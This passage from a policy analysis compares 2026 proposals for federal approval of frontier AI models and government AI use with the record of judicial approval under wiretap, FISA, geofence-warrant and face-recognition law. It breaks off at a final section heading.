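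Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to tighten the rules. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security and the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws to make clear that states would keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. The damage threshold came straight from California law, Cimino wrote, but it was probably time to reconsider it. Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and needs a meaningful legal standard to prevent abuse, but that the bar can't be so high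 that nobody uses the power when it's needed. The statement compared the procedure to existing ones for urgent workplace and chemical hazards.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the comparison undermines the draft. Under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down immediately and defend the decision in court soon afterwards, which is roughly how the Wiretap Act's emergency clause works. His approach seems better suited to a fast-moving danger, provided the deadline for going to court is as short as the Wiretap Act's 48 hours.

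Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace export controls. If that's right, Commerce could avoid the court by sending another letter like the one in June, and the high bar would protect developers much less than the critics assume.

Anthropic has since asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a "speed limit" on using new models to develop their successors. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A law that governs only releases would miss the danger of this practice, because a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it.

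### Approval by Congress

The bills above restrict what companies may release, but Cullen O'Keefe is more concerned with what the government may use. In LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, he proposes that Congress list "Protected Use Cases" and forbid federal agencies to use AI for them by default. The list might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal describing the system's safeguards, test results and authorised users. Congress could then approve that system by passing an ordinary law.

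O'Keefe's example is a system that combines purchased data, public camera footage and facts that people have reported to the government, for instance in mortgage applications. It picks out possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. The government would have collected all the initial information lawfully, so the Wiretap Act would not forbid the collection, and a judge might properly grant every warrant. Yet a president could use the system against political opponents and spare allies, and defendants rarely win by arguing that prosecutors singled them out.

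Today, such a president would need help from many officials, who might refuse, resign or fear prison. An obedient AI system would do none of these things. O'Keefe reasons that if a few systems could do most of a department's work, their design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate already has to confirm. A judge would struggle to provide this check, because each warrant application concerns one investigation and the abuse lies in the choice of whom to investigate.

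O'Keefe's proposal comes closest of all these to the Wiretap Act's original structure of a broad ban with a narrow exception. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would approve in advance some narrow, low-risk tools and the development and testing of prototypes. It would also set up its own office of AI experts, with separate staffs for the majority and minority parties.

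O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, but under this scheme gridlock would leave the ban in force, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint delay allows the model's release. The drawback is that agencies could wait years for useful systems, and their supporters would be tempted to slip broad exceptions into must-pass budget bills. Congress would also have to enact the ban, probably over a veto by the president it would restrain.

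| Proposal | Who can stop the AI | What it takes | Time limits | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint (June 2026) | Nobody; CAISI recommends changes | Not applicable | Set by law; release allowed if CAISI misses it | Public disclosure; liability for severe harms |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June 2026) | A court, at an attorney general's request | A licensed verifier's finding that the model is too dangerous | Verifiers report at least twice a year | The court itself |
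| Rasser (July 2026) | A review agency | A validated finding and written reasons | 30 days before release; 72 hours in an emergency | Court review; restrictions lapse if deadlines pass |
| Anthropic draft (October 2026) | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report imminent risk within 72 hours | The court decides without deference |
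| O'Keefe (2026), government use only | Congress, by not approving | Nothing; the ban applies until Congress lifts it | None; approvals may expire | President's signature or an override of the veto |

### Vetting without a statute

For now, the government vets frontier models without using any of these laws. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to develop classified tests and a voluntary framework for evaluating models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

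Other developers seem to have concluded that they should comply with government requests. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners, because the government had asked it to. It released the model more widely after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light" on July 8. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, with the administration deciding in secret which standards apply and who gets early access. OpenAI agreed to the delay, so the evidence of coercion is indirect, but the company had just watched a competitor lose its product worldwide and could hardly treat the request as optional.

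The arrangement became more formal on September 29, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Donald Trump. Amodei says the accord encourages the industry to bring in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

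The accord has moved faster than any bill, and it covers the companies that matter most. But voluntary commitments don't give anyone a right to a hearing or a written explanation, and a new president could abandon them as easily as the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

### Whether anyone should approve models at all

Some people reject any advance approval. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects a licensing agency to fall under the influence of the firms it regulates and to punish firms the president dislikes. Londoño cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as evidence that an agency can order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. Londoño sees a greater danger with AI because people use it to write and make pictures, so an official who can hold back a model may be able to influence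 what people can say with it.

Yet Londoño thinks the informal vetting of 2026 may be worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals. Nobody outside the negotiations knows why Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell in June but safe enough at the end of the month. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

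Both think tanks therefore want Congress to legislate, but in different ways. Londoño would confine the rules to significant risks, with clear standards and firm limits on regulators. The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary presidential power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. It sees the FRONTIER Act and another recent bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this approach.

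A new statute could be easier to defend on free speech grounds than export control. Rasser's agency would have to give written reasons and would be subject to the deadlines and court review that the 1999 *Bernstein* panel found missing from export licensing. Anthropic's draft goes further. It resembles the Supreme Court's rule in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a censor who wanted to ban a film to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. If courts decide that releasing a model is a form of speech, Anthropic's draft may be the most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, although it is the one safety advocates dislike most.

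Political abuse is harder to prevent by statute. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, but in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the sole director of an independent agency from dismissal by the president. The terms would be staggered, which suggests several leaders. That might help, but the Court has also been narrowing the exception for agencies led by a group. Federal judges have life tenure and are much harder to pressure. This is the best reason to leave the final decision to a court, even though a judge might have only days to settle a technical dispute that divides the experts.

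## Whether advance approval by a judge restrains anyone

Several proposals for regulating AI depend on judges being willing to refuse requests, and supporters of a wiretap-style order expect them to reject weak or abusive ones. People who would rather ban a capability, or have experts test it under a new statute, often doubt that judges do this, and the record of wiretap law seems at first to support that doubt.

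Judges authorized 73,006 wiretaps from 1968 to 2018 and refused 44, or about one refusal for every 1,660 authorizations. These totals come from yearly figures in *Title III Wiretap Orders*, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, compiled from court reports. Refusals were more common at the start, with 17 of the 44 coming before 1977, when judges authorized only a few hundred wiretaps a year. In 2015, the busiest year, judges authorized 4,148 and refused none. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) took this as a sign of overwhelming deference.

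The number of wiretaps has since fallen. Judges authorized 1,735 in 2025, 24% fewer than in 2024 and 58% fewer than in 2015, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Federal and state judges each granted about half. Narcotics was the most serious offence in 51% of applications, conspiracy in 7%, and homicide and assault in about 6%. The report's summary doesn't include the number of applications judges refused, although the Wiretap Act requires judges to report refusals.

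Nothing in the report suggests that stricter judges caused the fall. The Drug Enforcement Administration obtained 1,157 wiretaps in 2024, while it was clearing a backlog of cases, and 416 in 2025. Homeland Security investigators obtained 133 in 2024 and 23 in 2025, and they blamed the drop on government shutdowns, changed priorities and staff losses, among other things. Encryption probably explains some of the longer-term decline. State officers encountered it in seven wiretaps in 2015, according to The Intercept, and in 229 in 2025. They couldn't read the messages in 217 of those 229.

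### How the "super warrant" weakened

Lawyers sometimes call the wiretap order a "super warrant" because of its extra requirements. Granick, Toomey and colleagues (2019), in *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'*, argue that Congress and the courts have weakened those requirements, and that privacy advocates should stop treating the order as the gold standard for new surveillance tools. Most of the team worked for civil liberties groups.

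In 1968, the list of predicate offences that could justify a wiretap had 24 categories, nearly all clearly connected to national security or organised crime. Congress had amended the list 31 times by 2018, and investigators can now seek a wiretap over a false statement in a passport application or a failure to appear in court.

Judges have been lenient about the rule that other methods must have failed or look unlikely to work. One federal appeals court held that a wiretap doesn't have to be a last resort, and that the rule exists only to stop investigators from routinely starting with one. Another required only that agents give "serious consideration" to other methods and tell the judge why they expect them to fail.

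The minimization requirement, which tells agents to limit their interception of irrelevant communications, has also done little to restrain them. In *Scott v. United States* (1978), agents had recorded virtually all of a suspect's calls, although only 40% concerned the crime, and the Supreme Court declined to exclude the recordings. With text messages and email, officers generally collect everything and sort it afterwards. The average wiretap captured 658 communications in 1977, of which 40% were incriminating, and 5,989 in 2017, of which 20% were incriminating.

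The thirty-day limit on wiretaps has also been a weak restraint, because judges can extend it. They granted 1,242 extensions in 2025. One drug wiretap in Queens, New York, ran for 683 days after 24 extensions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024*.

Granick and colleagues also argue that regulating wiretaps made them respectable. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed outlawing all wiretapping, public and private, except where national security was at stake. Congress instead created a lawful procedure, and a practice that might have disappeared from ordinary policing became routine. Granick and colleagues fear that a court order for face surveillance would have the same effect. They urge any legislators who choose that approach to write new language, with objective criteria for necessity and prompt deletion of innocent people's data.

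That advice is sound, because judges tend to give copied words their old meaning. The Georgetown model act copies its wording on other investigative methods, and a court would probably read that wording as loosely as the appeals courts read the original.

The argument about the growing list of offences is weaker. Drug cases were already a close second to gambling in 1969, and by 2007 narcotics accounted for 1,792 of 2,208 orders, so most of the growth in orders up to then came from crimes that Congress had listed from the start. The narcotics share has since dropped to about half, which may mean that the newer offences matter more, but some of the remaining cases are drug crimes recorded under other headings.

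The history in the article also gives little reason to think a ban would have worked better. The Justice Department decided that the 1934 ban left its agents free to listen as long as they didn't divulge what they heard, and it ran 517 wiretaps in 1944. In 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson banned wiretapping altogether, but his ban lasted about two months. The article acknowledges that the 1968 Act may not have caused the later increase. Its figures stop in 2017, when judges authorized more than twice as many wiretaps as they did in 2025.

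### What a refusal rate can hide

Defenders of the wiretap order reply that judges see few weak applications because investigators don't send them. A federal agent must persuade supervisors and a senior Justice Department official before applying to a judge, and must swear to the facts. Cost also discourages weak applications. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, and a 90-day drug investigation in Michigan cost $2.8 million. These figures are rough, since prosecutors supplied cost data for fewer than half the orders and some reports are implausible, such as the $4.5 billion that one New York county reported in 2023.

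The best evidence for the reply comes from the foreign intelligence court, because two official bodies count its decisions differently. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified eight. But the government has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and judges can warn that they won't grant it as written. The courts' own administrators, who also count what happens to the drafts, reported that the court received 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, granted 157, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright.

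The court looks like a rubber stamp on the first count, but on the second it changed or refused 39% of what the government asked for. The comparable share for 2024 was about 26%, calculated from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' table. A modification may only add a reporting requirement, or it may shorten the surveillance or tighten the minimization rules. The second count understates the court's influence in one respect, because it leaves out cases in which the government answered a judge's questions by adding facts to its application.

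Even this count is little help in judging earlier decades. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court refused 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 in the previous forty years or so. Some of that jump is probably due to the new way of counting, since the courts began publishing their own figures only after Congress required it in 2015.

In January 2025 the court also turned down an FBI request to use a new, classified surveillance technique, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025). The judge appointed an outside adviser, called an amicus curiae, to help with the novel legal questions. The court found that the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities the FBI wanted to monitor.

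The foreign intelligence court has regular applicants, a week to read drafts and advisers it can call on. An ordinary wiretap judge works alone, usually on one application from one agency, and has no such help. Under a 2024 law, the foreign intelligence court must also have attorneys review surveillance applications, and the government must disclose any information it knows of that might clear the target, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). If advance approval works better there, this support is probably the reason, and the face recognition bills don't provide it.

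However, a careful court can restrain only what it reviews. The individual orders in force in 2025 covered about 606 targets. That year the government targeted roughly 349,823 foreigners abroad under section 702 of the foreign intelligence law, where the court approves the general rules but not each target. The face recognition bills with a 72-hour threshold have a similar gap.

### When the judge has nothing to decide

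A judge must approve a pen register order but has no real decision to make, because the statute requires the court to grant any properly certified request. Justice Department agencies obtained 24,383 original orders in 2021, according to the department's *Report on the Use of Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices*. The report does not list refusals, which would be rare under this rule.

In 2014 U.S. Department of Justice agencies obtained 23,223 pen register orders, about 18 times the 1,279 wiretaps that federal judges authorized. The easy standard is one reason for the gap, but pen registers are also much cheaper and need nobody to listen. Still, nothing in the approval procedure slowed their spread to the internet. By the department's count, the number of pen registers for email and networks rose from 1,201 in 2014 to 16,016 in 2021.

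Cost may restrain wiretaps as much as judges do, but many uses of AI are cheap. A face search, for example, costs almost nothing. Software that transcribes and summarises calls could make wiretaps cheaper too, by doing work that agents now do themselves. A legislator who copies the wiretap order for an AI tool would require an application and a judge's approval, but would not reproduce the expense that may have kept the number of wiretaps low.

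### The British double lock

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants to authorize an interception must decide that it is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. This is known as the "double lock". In urgent cases the surveillance can start first, and the commissioner has until the end of the third working day to decide. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners' office, to reconsider.

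Critics of the scheme focus on the standard of review. Commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, which courts use to check whether an official acted lawfully and reasonably. This can be much less demanding than deciding the question afresh. The Act tries to make the review stricter by telling commissioners to take enough care to meet its privacy duties, so the strictness depends a good deal on the commissioner.

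Two features of the British system would suit AI better than the American one. Under the principle of proportionality, a commissioner can weigh how many innocent people a tool would affect, whereas an American judge mainly considers the suspect. The commissioner's office also has a panel of technical advisers and inspects the agencies afterwards, so the people who approve warrants can learn how officers used earlier ones. A low refusal rate would be as hard to interpret in Britain as in the United States, but inspections give the office another way to find problems.

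### What data would settle the argument

Researchers would need to know about the requests that never became orders to distinguish a judge who deters weak requests from one who signs everything. The courts could count the drafts that investigators withdrew or rewrote, as the foreign intelligence court does, and agencies could count the requests their own lawyers stopped.

They would also need to know what the approved searches found. Suppose a state starts to require a warrant for face searches. If the number of searches falls and a larger share of them leads to the right person, the rule is probably screening out weak requests. If the number falls but the share stays the same, the rule is stopping good searches along with bad ones. If neither changes, the judge isn't making much difference. Crime rates and software change too, so a comparison with a similar state that kept its old rule would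 help.

Wiretap reports offer a little evidence of how well judges screen applications. The share of intercepted communications that were incriminating, a crude measure of success, fell from 40% in 1977 to 20% in 2017, which counts somewhat against the idea that judges screen well. But people now send many more short messages than they once made phone calls, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. The wiretap totals may also be too low. Granick and colleagues cite an analysis in which four phone companies together reported about three times as many wiretaps as the courts did.

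Face recognition has no equivalent of the Wiretap Report. Congress has not passed a law requiring one, and it's hard to tell whether any judge has ever refused an order for a face recognition search. The early Massachusetts figure, one request based on a court order in two months, counts only requests that reached the state police, so it would leave out any application a judge refused. The EU's AI Act should eventually produce better data, because national authorities' yearly reports to the Commission must include the number and results of decisions on requests to use live face recognition. Those reports will cover refusals, but not requests that police dropped before a decision.

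### What a judge would examine in an AI application

A judge reviewing a wiretap application mostly assesses facts about people. An application to use AI also raises questions about the tool, and judges are well placed to answer only some of them.

Judges are used to assessing the purpose of a face recognition search. They can decide whether the crime is serious enough, whether the person in the picture probably committed it, and whether officers have tried other methods. They can review the choice of database almost as easily, by limiting the search to mugshots or allowing driver's licence photos as well.

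Error rates are much harder. The vendor's figure may come from sharp, well-lit portraits, while the police have a blurred still from a shop camera. The rate also depends on the threshold, the degree of similarity at which the software reports a match. Lowering it produces matches to more culprits and more innocent people.

Even specialists confuse the error rates of different kinds of face software. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026), a law review article that argues for face recognition warrants, cites a 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, that found an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and under 1% for lighter-skinned men. That study tested programs that guess whether a face is male or female, not software that picks one person out of a database. The unequal error rates are a good reason to test police software for the same problem, but a judge who put 34.7% into an order as the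 chance of a false match would be badly mistaken.

Unlike a phone line under a thirty-day wiretap, an AI system can change overnight when its vendor updates the software. The test results in the application would then describe a version that officers no longer use. The order could name the model version and the threshold, much as a warrant names the house to search, and require officers to return to the judge if either changes. With a general-purpose model, the instructions officers give it would need recording too, since a different prompt can produce a different list of suspects.

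Even if police promise that a trained officer will review every match from a face search, the officer may simply agree with the software. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver after such a search, although he had visible tattoos on both arms and the person in the surveillance images had none. A judge could ask that the reviewer not see the software's ranking, or that a second officer compare the pictures without knowing which candidate the first one chose.

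### Ten million faces

As a hypothetical example, suppose police search a database of 10 million faces using software that wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Each search will produce about 10 innocent candidates. Suppose also that the culprit is in the database half the time, and that the software always finds the culprit when they are. Searches will then produce an average of 10 innocent candidates and 0.5 culprits, so about 5% of candidates (0.5 out of 10.5) will be the right person.

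An error rate of one in a million sounds negligible, and a judge who read it in an application might assume that a match is almost certainly correct. What undoes it is the size of the database. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Faces searched | False matches per million comparisons | Chance the culprit is in the database | Innocent candidates, on average | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
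|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 50% | 10 | 5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 100% | 10 | 9% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 50% |

Searching a hundredth as many faces helps more than making the software ten times more accurate, even if the culprit is much less likely to be among them. This advantage supports the Georgetown rule that police should search mugshots before everyone's licence photos. However, the smaller search usually finds nobody, and the rule means that people with an arrest record bear more of the risk of a false match.

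Detroit's police chief once estimated that the city's system misidentified suspects in 96% of cases, according to Jones. That is close to the 95% of wrong candidates in the first row, partly by luck, but the cause is probably similar. A large enough database will contain strangers who look like the suspect.

The judge who approves the search can improve these odds by limiting the database, but can't know in advance who the search will return. The judge decides whether police have good enough reason to search. How far to trust a particular match depends on how many other candidates there were, how closely each resembled the picture, and most of all what else the police learn about them.

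Suppose the culprit in the first row must live near the crime scene, and only one in 100 people in the database does. Checking addresses would reduce the 10 innocent candidates to 0.1 on average and raise the right person's share from 5% to about 83%. An eyewitness who picks the candidate's photo adds much less, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit, so police need evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

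In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a face recognition search falsely matched him to a picture from a shop's security camera. They had done little to check the match before they obtained an arrest warrant. Police had a warrant for Oliver too, so going to court after the search didn't prevent either wrongful arrest. Presumably the applications didn't explain how little the match proved.

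A second approval therefore helps only if the judge learns what the search produced. Judges could authorize the search and the use of its results separately, as courts have tried to do with the stages of a geofence warrant. At the second stage, police would have to disclose the other candidates, the similarity scores and any evidence pointing away from the person they want to arrest. Maryland's rule that a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause is simpler, and it would have required the Detroit officers to find other evidence against Williams before they went to his home.

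## Whether rules on collecting data reach AI that analyses it

Judges can screen only the requests that the law requires officers to make, and the older surveillance statutes mostly require requests when officers acquire information. The Wiretap Act applies when officers intercept a call, and the Stored Communications Act applies when they demand records from a company. Much of AI's power comes from analysing information after it has been collected. Software can combine licence plate sightings, payments, phone locations and messages that the government already holds or can buy, and find connections that analysts would never have had time to look for. If the government obtained each piece lawfully, officers seldom need permission to combine them.

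Since 1988 the Privacy Act has required written agreements before federal agencies match certain records from different databases by computer, but it mainly covers checks on benefits and federal employees, not the search for suspects. People who think the old statutes are enough can argue that AI can't analyse data the government doesn't have, so strict limits on collection also limit analysis. Whether that's true depends on how much data the government still gets without a warrant.

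### Nineteen phones near a bank

Police now generally need a warrant for phone location records because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. In May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but police couldn't identify him. That June a magistrate granted them a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to search Location History, a log of users' phone positions recorded about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

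The warrant covered the area within 150 metres of the credit union, including a church. Google first gave police anonymous data on the 19 users whose phones were in that area during the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the area. Officers then picked three, and Google supplied their names, one of which was Okello Chatrie.

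The magistrate approved the circle, the times and the procedure, but officers decided whom to follow beyond the circle and whom to identify. The warrant required them only to "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that they first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine users they settled on had travelled to or from places that included homes, a school and a hospital, and a record that leads to someone's home comes close to identifying them even without a name.

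Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location records from a company. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed for a different reason, making the vote 6–3. In *Carpenter*, the Court had required a warrant for seven days or more of location records from phone companies and left shorter periods open. The government argued that two hours of records was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that police could easily get around a time limit. If they could get six hours of data without a warrant, an officer might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

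That reasoning counts against the 72-hour threshold in the federal and Minnesota face recognition bills. It isn't conclusive, because a phone, unlike a street camera, goes into private homes.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location. Kagan replied that users had not "truly shared" their locations. Google repeatedly prompted them to switch the feature on and warned Android users that their phones would not work correctly without it. The prompt didn't tell users how often the feature would record their location or that police might get the data.

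The Court left the warrant's validity undecided and sent the case back to the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, to decide whether police had shown probable cause and described the search precisely enough at each step. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third steps unconstitutional because officers never had to justify the extra data to a magistrate. Chatrie will probably gain nothing either way. Courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good-faith reliance on a warrant, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

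Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie had given Google his location in exchange for a service and accepted the risk that Google would pass it on, as bank customers do with their payments. He also objected that the Court was ruling on an obsolete procedure, since Google had moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025. His best argument was that card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist as clearly as a phone can, yet police still don't need a warrant for bank records. He asked how the majority's rule would apply to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments.

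### What the third-party doctrine still covers

A subpoena or a court order under the Stored Communications Act is no longer enough to obtain phone location records, however short the period they cover, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). The ruling should matter even though Google has changed its service, because many other apps track their users. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise location.

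But Kagan distinguished the old cases on bank records and dialled numbers without overruling them, so the pen register statute keeps its constitutional basis. Alito's list therefore matters for AI in a way he probably didn't intend. A card payment has a time and usually a place. Software that combines a person's payments with delivery addresses and toll records could reconstruct much of the movement that *Chatrie* protects, using records that police can get without a warrant.

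Purchased data is an even larger gap. Data brokers collect and sell personal information, including location data from phone apps. The majority did not discuss government purchases of such data, and its wording could support either side. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", which suggests compulsion. But the formal holding applies when the government "accesses" location records, which could include paying for them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for phone location data it had bought, and agencies could read *Chatrie* the same way.

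Consent makes the question harder. Someone who agreed to let a weather app sell their location may have "truly shared" it, and ZwillGen lists what kind of consent would suffice among the issues the Court left open. Gorsuch's approach might not protect that person either. He treated Location History as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms called it the user's information and let the user edit or delete it. Users of an app whose terms let the company sell their data would have a weaker claim.

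Police also collect data themselves. Automated licence plate readers photograph passing cars and store the pictures, which AI lets officers search with phrases such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". Federal courts have generally found that plate readers do not violate the Fourth Amendment because anyone can see a number plate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Some judges have warned that this could change as police link more cameras and add AI. One wrote that such surveillance could become too intrusive at some point and asked, "But when?" The appeals court in Richmond found a limit in a case about Baltimore police, who recorded a large part of the city from the air for about 12 hours a day.

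*Chatrie* may make that argument harder to win. Kagan rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only once surveillance "goes too far". A court might therefore have to decide whether each query of a plate database is a Fourth Amendment search, however many cameras feed it. Judges who think a single photo of a number plate is harmless may be reluctant to say yes.

### Searching messages the government already has

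Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates the collection of data more strictly than its later use. It lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want, and a secret surveillance court reviews the certifications and the accompanying rules each year. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains that the government may not target Americans.

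But Americans write to foreigners, so the agencies also collect Americans' messages. The FBI can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Critics call this a "backdoor search" because agents would need a warrant to get the same messages from the American's email provider.

The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The House nonetheless came close to adding a warrant rule in April 2024, when an amendment to require one failed on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Congress made 56 other changes instead, and supporters and critics still disagree about what those changes achieved (CyberScoop, 2026).

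The argument resumed in 2026. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to write a statement for searches about Americans, according to ABC News (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the bill contained no warrant requirement and that the Senate declined to take it up. Congress instead agreed on a 45-day extension. Wyden supported the extension only after leaders of the Senate intelligence committee made a deal with him over declassifying a surveillance court opinion from March, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

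Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but collection continued because the surveillance court had approved new certifications in March, and the statute lets them run until they expire in March 2027. Companies that refuse to comply risk large fines, according to EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley nevertheless warned of a "potential significant gap" in intelligence. Some lawmakers feared that companies would go to court and stop supplying data in the meantime, although McDaniel found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

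In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Two leading Democrats on intelligence, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew it before the new Congress meets (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Opponents want to wait because the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on changes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

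The expiry date did little to restrain analysis. The agencies kept the messages they had already collected, and the lapse added no new rule for searching them.

| Data | What officers need to get it | What limits later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location records demanded from a company | A warrant, except in emergencies | The warrant's own terms, if it sets any |
| Phone location records bought from a broker | Payment; courts haven't settled whether they need a warrant | Mostly agency policy |
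| Number plates photographed by police cameras | No warrant, in most federal rulings | Agency policy and some state laws |
| Bank records | A subpoena is enough | Mostly agency policy |
| Foreigners' messages under Section 702, including those to and from Americans | Yearly court approval of general rules | Search rules that the surveillance court approves, without a warrant for each search |

### What "any lawful use" allows

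In early 2026 the Defense Department pressed AI companies to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first restriction drew wide attention to the use of AI for mass surveillance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. He wrote that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could automatically assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Pentagon officials answered that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they said was already illegal. They also said that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military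 may carry out.

The Pentagon's second point has some force. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one, but nobody elected Anthropic, and a commander can't plan around a tool whose maker might object halfway through an operation. The first point is weaker because it depends on what counts as surveillance. If officers don't need a warrant to buy location records and ask a model who attended a protest, a contract for "any lawful use" allows them to do so unless some other rule forbids it.

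When Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, who also handled *Ambriz v. Google*, blocked these measures with a preliminary injunction, finding that the company would probably be able to show that the government had punished it for its public criticism. But in April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a similar designation, made under another statute, while it reviewed the case.

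These rulings were about how the government treated a supplier and did not decide whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be lawful. In March, OpenAI amended its own agreement with the Pentagon to bar the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. So a contract can cover purchases and analysis that no statute clearly covers. But the people whose data is involved can't enforce it, and the two parties can change it at any time.

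### Bills that would move the trigger

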